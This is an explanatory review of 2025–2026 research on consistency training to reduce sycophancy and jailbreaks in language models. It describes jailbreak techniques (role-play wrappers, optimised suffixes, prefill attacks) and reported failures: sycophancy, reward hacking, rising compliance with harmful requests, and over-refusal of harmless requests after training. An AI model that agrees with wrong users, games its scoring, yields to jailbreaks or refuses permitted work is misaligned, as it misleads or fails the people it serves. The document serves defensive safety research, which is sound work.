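*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two training methods for reducing jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which makes the same request but adds a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play around a harmful request.

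Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, works on the model's output.

1. The original model responds to the clean prompt.
2. The researchers attach this response to the wrapped prompt. For jailbreaks, they keep only the cases where the model refuses the clean request but complies with the wrapped one.
3. They train the model to give the clean response after the wrapped prompt.

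If *y* is the clean response, training minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens of *y*, wrapped prompt)

If the clean response is the single token "A" and the model gives it a probability of 20% after the wrapped prompt, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 80% lowers the loss to 0.22.

The model's own responses match its current abilities. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on sycophancy examples answered by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. When Gemini was trained on its own answers instead, its accuracy was 89.1%.

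### Copying the activations

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations. The researchers first tried activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. When they copied the clean prompt's activations into the run on the wrapped prompt at every layer, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Copying activations at a single layer gave 65%.

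ACT trains the model to produce such activations by itself. If *h*(*t*, *l*) is the list of activations for token *t* at layer *l*, training minimises

loss = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(*t*, *l*; wrapped) − *h*₀(*t*, *l*; clean)‖²

where *h*₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. If the cue comes first, the shared ending includes the whole question. If the cue comes last, little remains except chat template tokens. Optimised suffixes act mainly through these tokens, so even a short shared ending might help. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT was less effective against jailbreaks with text at the end, but still reduced them.

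### Fewer jailbreaks, more refusals

The table gives results in percent for the original model, then after ACT, then after BCT. The harmful requests come from the ClearHarm collection, with jailbreaks added. The harmless ones come from WildJailbreak and resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Resisted a wrong suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
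| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

The two methods did about equally well against sycophancy, though Gemini had little room to improve. BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it also made Gemini refuse a quarter of the harmless requests. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, BCT reduced the share that Gemini answered from 89.5% to 77.9%. These sets contain only 105 and 86 requests. All of the requests look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer needless refusals.

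Irpan and colleagues' choice of training data probably explains much of this side effect. They kept only cases in which added context had wrongly led the model to comply, so every jailbreak example trained it to refuse. None of these examples included context that makes a suspicious request acceptable. They expect that adding harmless requests of this kind would reduce the problem. Some of their other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less of the side effect.

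### Correcting the model's own responses

BCT shows the model a good response but doesn't correct the bad one that the model would have given. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model respond to the wrapped prompt and train it on that response. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and scores each token:

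δₜ = log *p*_student(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log *p*_teacher(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, clean prompt)

Suppose the student opens its response with "Sure", and the student gave that opening a probability of 60% while the teacher gives it 1%. Then δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and training makes this opening less likely. If both give the same probability, δ is zero. The student produces new responses throughout training, so the corrections apply to the mistakes it currently makes.

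Averaged over three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% under BCT. Some of these answers would have been wrong even without the suggestion, and the share caused by the suggestion fell to between 1 and 3 percentage points.

On 100 held-out jailbreaks similar to those used in training, both methods reduced successful attacks from over 30% to 4% or less. The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended model, and on-policy training still stopped about 99% of attacks. The size of its advantage over BCT is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of these attacks that succeeded against BCT: 13% in the abstract, 87% in the introduction and 5% in the results.

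Jailbreak training with BCT also reduced one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on three general tests, while on-policy training preserved much more of its ability. However, the BCT run used a learning rate ten times as high, which may partly explain the difference.

### Consistency at different depths

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two internal targets to BCT and ACT. MLPCT matches activations inside the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. AttCT matches attention weights, using a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The table shows percentages averaged over five models. The second column shows how much of the original shift towards wrong suggestions remained on held-out questions.

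| Training | Remaining sycophancy | ClearHarm attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 |
| BCT | 78 | 36 |
| ACT | 4 | – |
| MLPCT | 19 | 37 |
| AttCT | 2 | 27 |

The table omits a jailbreak figure for ACT because the paper reports one but states elsewhere that the researchers did not run the test.

BCT's lack of effect on jailbreaks contrasts with the earlier results. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues had reduced ClearHarm attack success from 76.4% to 11.0%, while Gautam and colleagues saw it go from 49% to 51%. The two groups used different training data, jailbreaks and ways of updating the model, so a method's success seems to depend heavily on how researchers apply it. AttCT's results also differed between models, which its average does not show. It halved attack success on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

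The internal methods cannot train a model to resist prefill attacks. In these attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as an agreement to help. Prompt tokens cannot attend to these later words, so their activations are the same with and without the attack, and matching them gives the model nothing to learn from. BCT, which trains on the output, eliminated the extra compliance that prefill attacks caused in both models tested.

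### Does the request attend too much to its wrapping?

Gautam and colleagues hypothesised that jailbreaks work because the request's tokens attend too much to the text around them. If so, those tokens should attend more to the surrounding text when the model complies than when it refuses.

One study put requests from AdvBench into four kinds of readable jailbreak and tested them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The jailbreaks drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Other measures, such as how widely each head spread its attention, did not distinguish compliance from refusal either.

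In another test, the researchers gave models the same jailbreak 100 times and tried to predict compliance from the activations. Simple classifiers predicted it well for a Llama and a Gemma model. But the prompt never changed, so each model's state before its first word was the same every time. The classifiers could only use differences that arose after the model began responding, such as an opening apology. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how the jailbreak affected the processing of the prompt.

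In a final, causal test, switching off selected attention heads made the models comply with fewer jailbreaks and hardly changed their behaviour on harmless prompts. Weakening the heads had only small and inconsistent effects. Some heads therefore help to cause compliance, but the amount of attention from the request to the text wrapped around it does not predict compliance.

These results are compatible with the evidence that optimised suffixes capture the template tokens' attention, because Gautam and colleagues measured attention from the request's own tokens, which cannot attend to a suffix that comes after them. But the negative result counts against using attention capture to explain all jailbreaks.

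### Cues unlike those in training

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. Every method used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with the user's suggestion placed first. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

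When the suggestion also came first in testing, each method removed at least 80% of the errors the suggestion caused. When it came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. Later suggestions might be more persuasive, so the researchers also compared suggestions that the original model had followed about equally often. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect of suggestions placed before the options, but only 17% for those placed after. Training BCT with suggestions in four positions made it work against suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this halved its effectiveness against those at the beginning.

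The training also transferred weakly to five other kinds of cue, including misleading facts, misleading arguments and worked examples with wrong answers. On Llama, BCT reduced their average effect by only 0.05 percentage points. RMCT transferred best, though on Gemma this was partly because the model had come to prefer the letter D, which it chose for 54% of questions without any cue. This preference is a partial version of the useless solution that satisfies the invariance equation.

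Training did not remove the mechanism through which a cue influences the answer. The researchers took a few attention heads known to carry such cues and reset them to the values they have without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. A cue that gets past the trained correction can therefore still influence the answer through the same heads as before.

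Some of BCT's benefit may have little to do with cues. Training Gemma on its own answers to clean prompts achieved two thirds of BCT's effect on the trained cue. Gautam and colleagues also found that BCT on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy in Gemma 3 27B but did not reduce jailbreaks.

These corrections were weakest at the end of the request, where an optimised suffix sits, so they may work less well against such suffixes. But the position results come from two small models answering multiple-choice questions. Irpan and colleagues included hostile suffixes in their jailbreak training, but their results combine suffixes with role-plays and other attacks, so the gains could come mostly from attacks written in readable text.

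Unlike the cues in these tests, arithmetic distractors do not point to a particular answer. One could train a model on pairs of problems with and without an added irrelevant sentence, then test it on new kinds of distractor. The test should also include problems in which a similar sentence matters. For example, if a problem mentions a service fee on restaurant bills above $26, the model should ignore the fee when the bill is smaller but add it when the bill is $30.

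### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The people who write the pairs for consistency training must decide which cues the model should ignore, because the training itself does not identify them. Even a user's guess can be relevant. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 40%, B 35%, and C and D 12.5% each. A user who is right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, suggests B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises to 71%, so a good reasoner should switch from A to B.

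Gupta and colleagues found that all four methods weakened the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions that the models otherwise got wrong, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. This is partly a reasonable response to the training data, because only 239 of the 1,213 training suggestions (20%) were correct, which is worse than random guessing among four options.

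The trained models also didn't learn to keep the answers they were confident about and accept suggestions when they were unsure. A model could do this even if it had no way of recognising a correct suggestion when it didn't know the answer. Across all positions, helpful suggestions lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as harmful ones, excluding BCT on Llama, where the correction was weak. Using the correct answers to choose the training targets for BCT mostly weakened the whole correction instead of making it selective.

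The problem is more serious for harmful requests, where context can excuse a request or make it worse. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine is ordinary from a pharmacist but alarming from someone who has just described feeling hopeless. A model that responds identically to both will either refuse the pharmacist or miss the sign of danger. It may be sensible to train a model to discount claims that excuse a request while keeping it sensitive to signs of danger, because anyone seeking forbidden information can claim to be a pharmacist, but few people have a reason to invent a sign of danger.

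An excuse attached to a harmful request is sometimes relevant to how a model should respond. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim. The researchers treat the film as an irrelevant frame around a request for a phishing script, and count their trained model's refusal as a success. But films do contain such scenes, and a model could write one without giving usable instructions. Gautam and colleagues trained a model to ignore biographical facts that had led it to speak as Hitler. The model then stopped adopting any of the 44 personas in the test, including Marie Curie and Mozart. That is a safe default, but a history teacher might want a model to speak as historical figures.

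The same training can also teach a model that a detail matters. In one example from Han and colleagues, the student saw only a request for a snack recipe for a 20-month-old, while the teacher was also told that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. On-policy training taught models to mention such dangers in unfamiliar subject areas, and it did better than ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also caused some needless refusals, lowering the score on harmless requests from 0.89 to 0.81.

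### When the clean answer is already bad

All these methods rely on the model behaving well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it does not. They first trained open models to have particular faults, then applied seven consistency methods. ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. Sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs with ACT but only 13 with BCT, which could be chance.

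This probably happened because the models' answers to clean prompts already contained the fault, so training copied it into more situations. The models that Irpan and colleagues used were mostly sound on clean prompts, which explains why the same methods helped them. The effect also depended on earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models, which had not been trained as assistants, but hardly changed in the versions that had.

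By contrast, ACT reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 points, and BCT reduced it by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one prompt to another and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, while sycophancy followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement.

The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Compliance increased in 489 of 494 runs, and the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on harmless material can also weaken refusal, so the increase may not come from training for consistency in particular. Developers would still need to test refusal again after using any of these methods.
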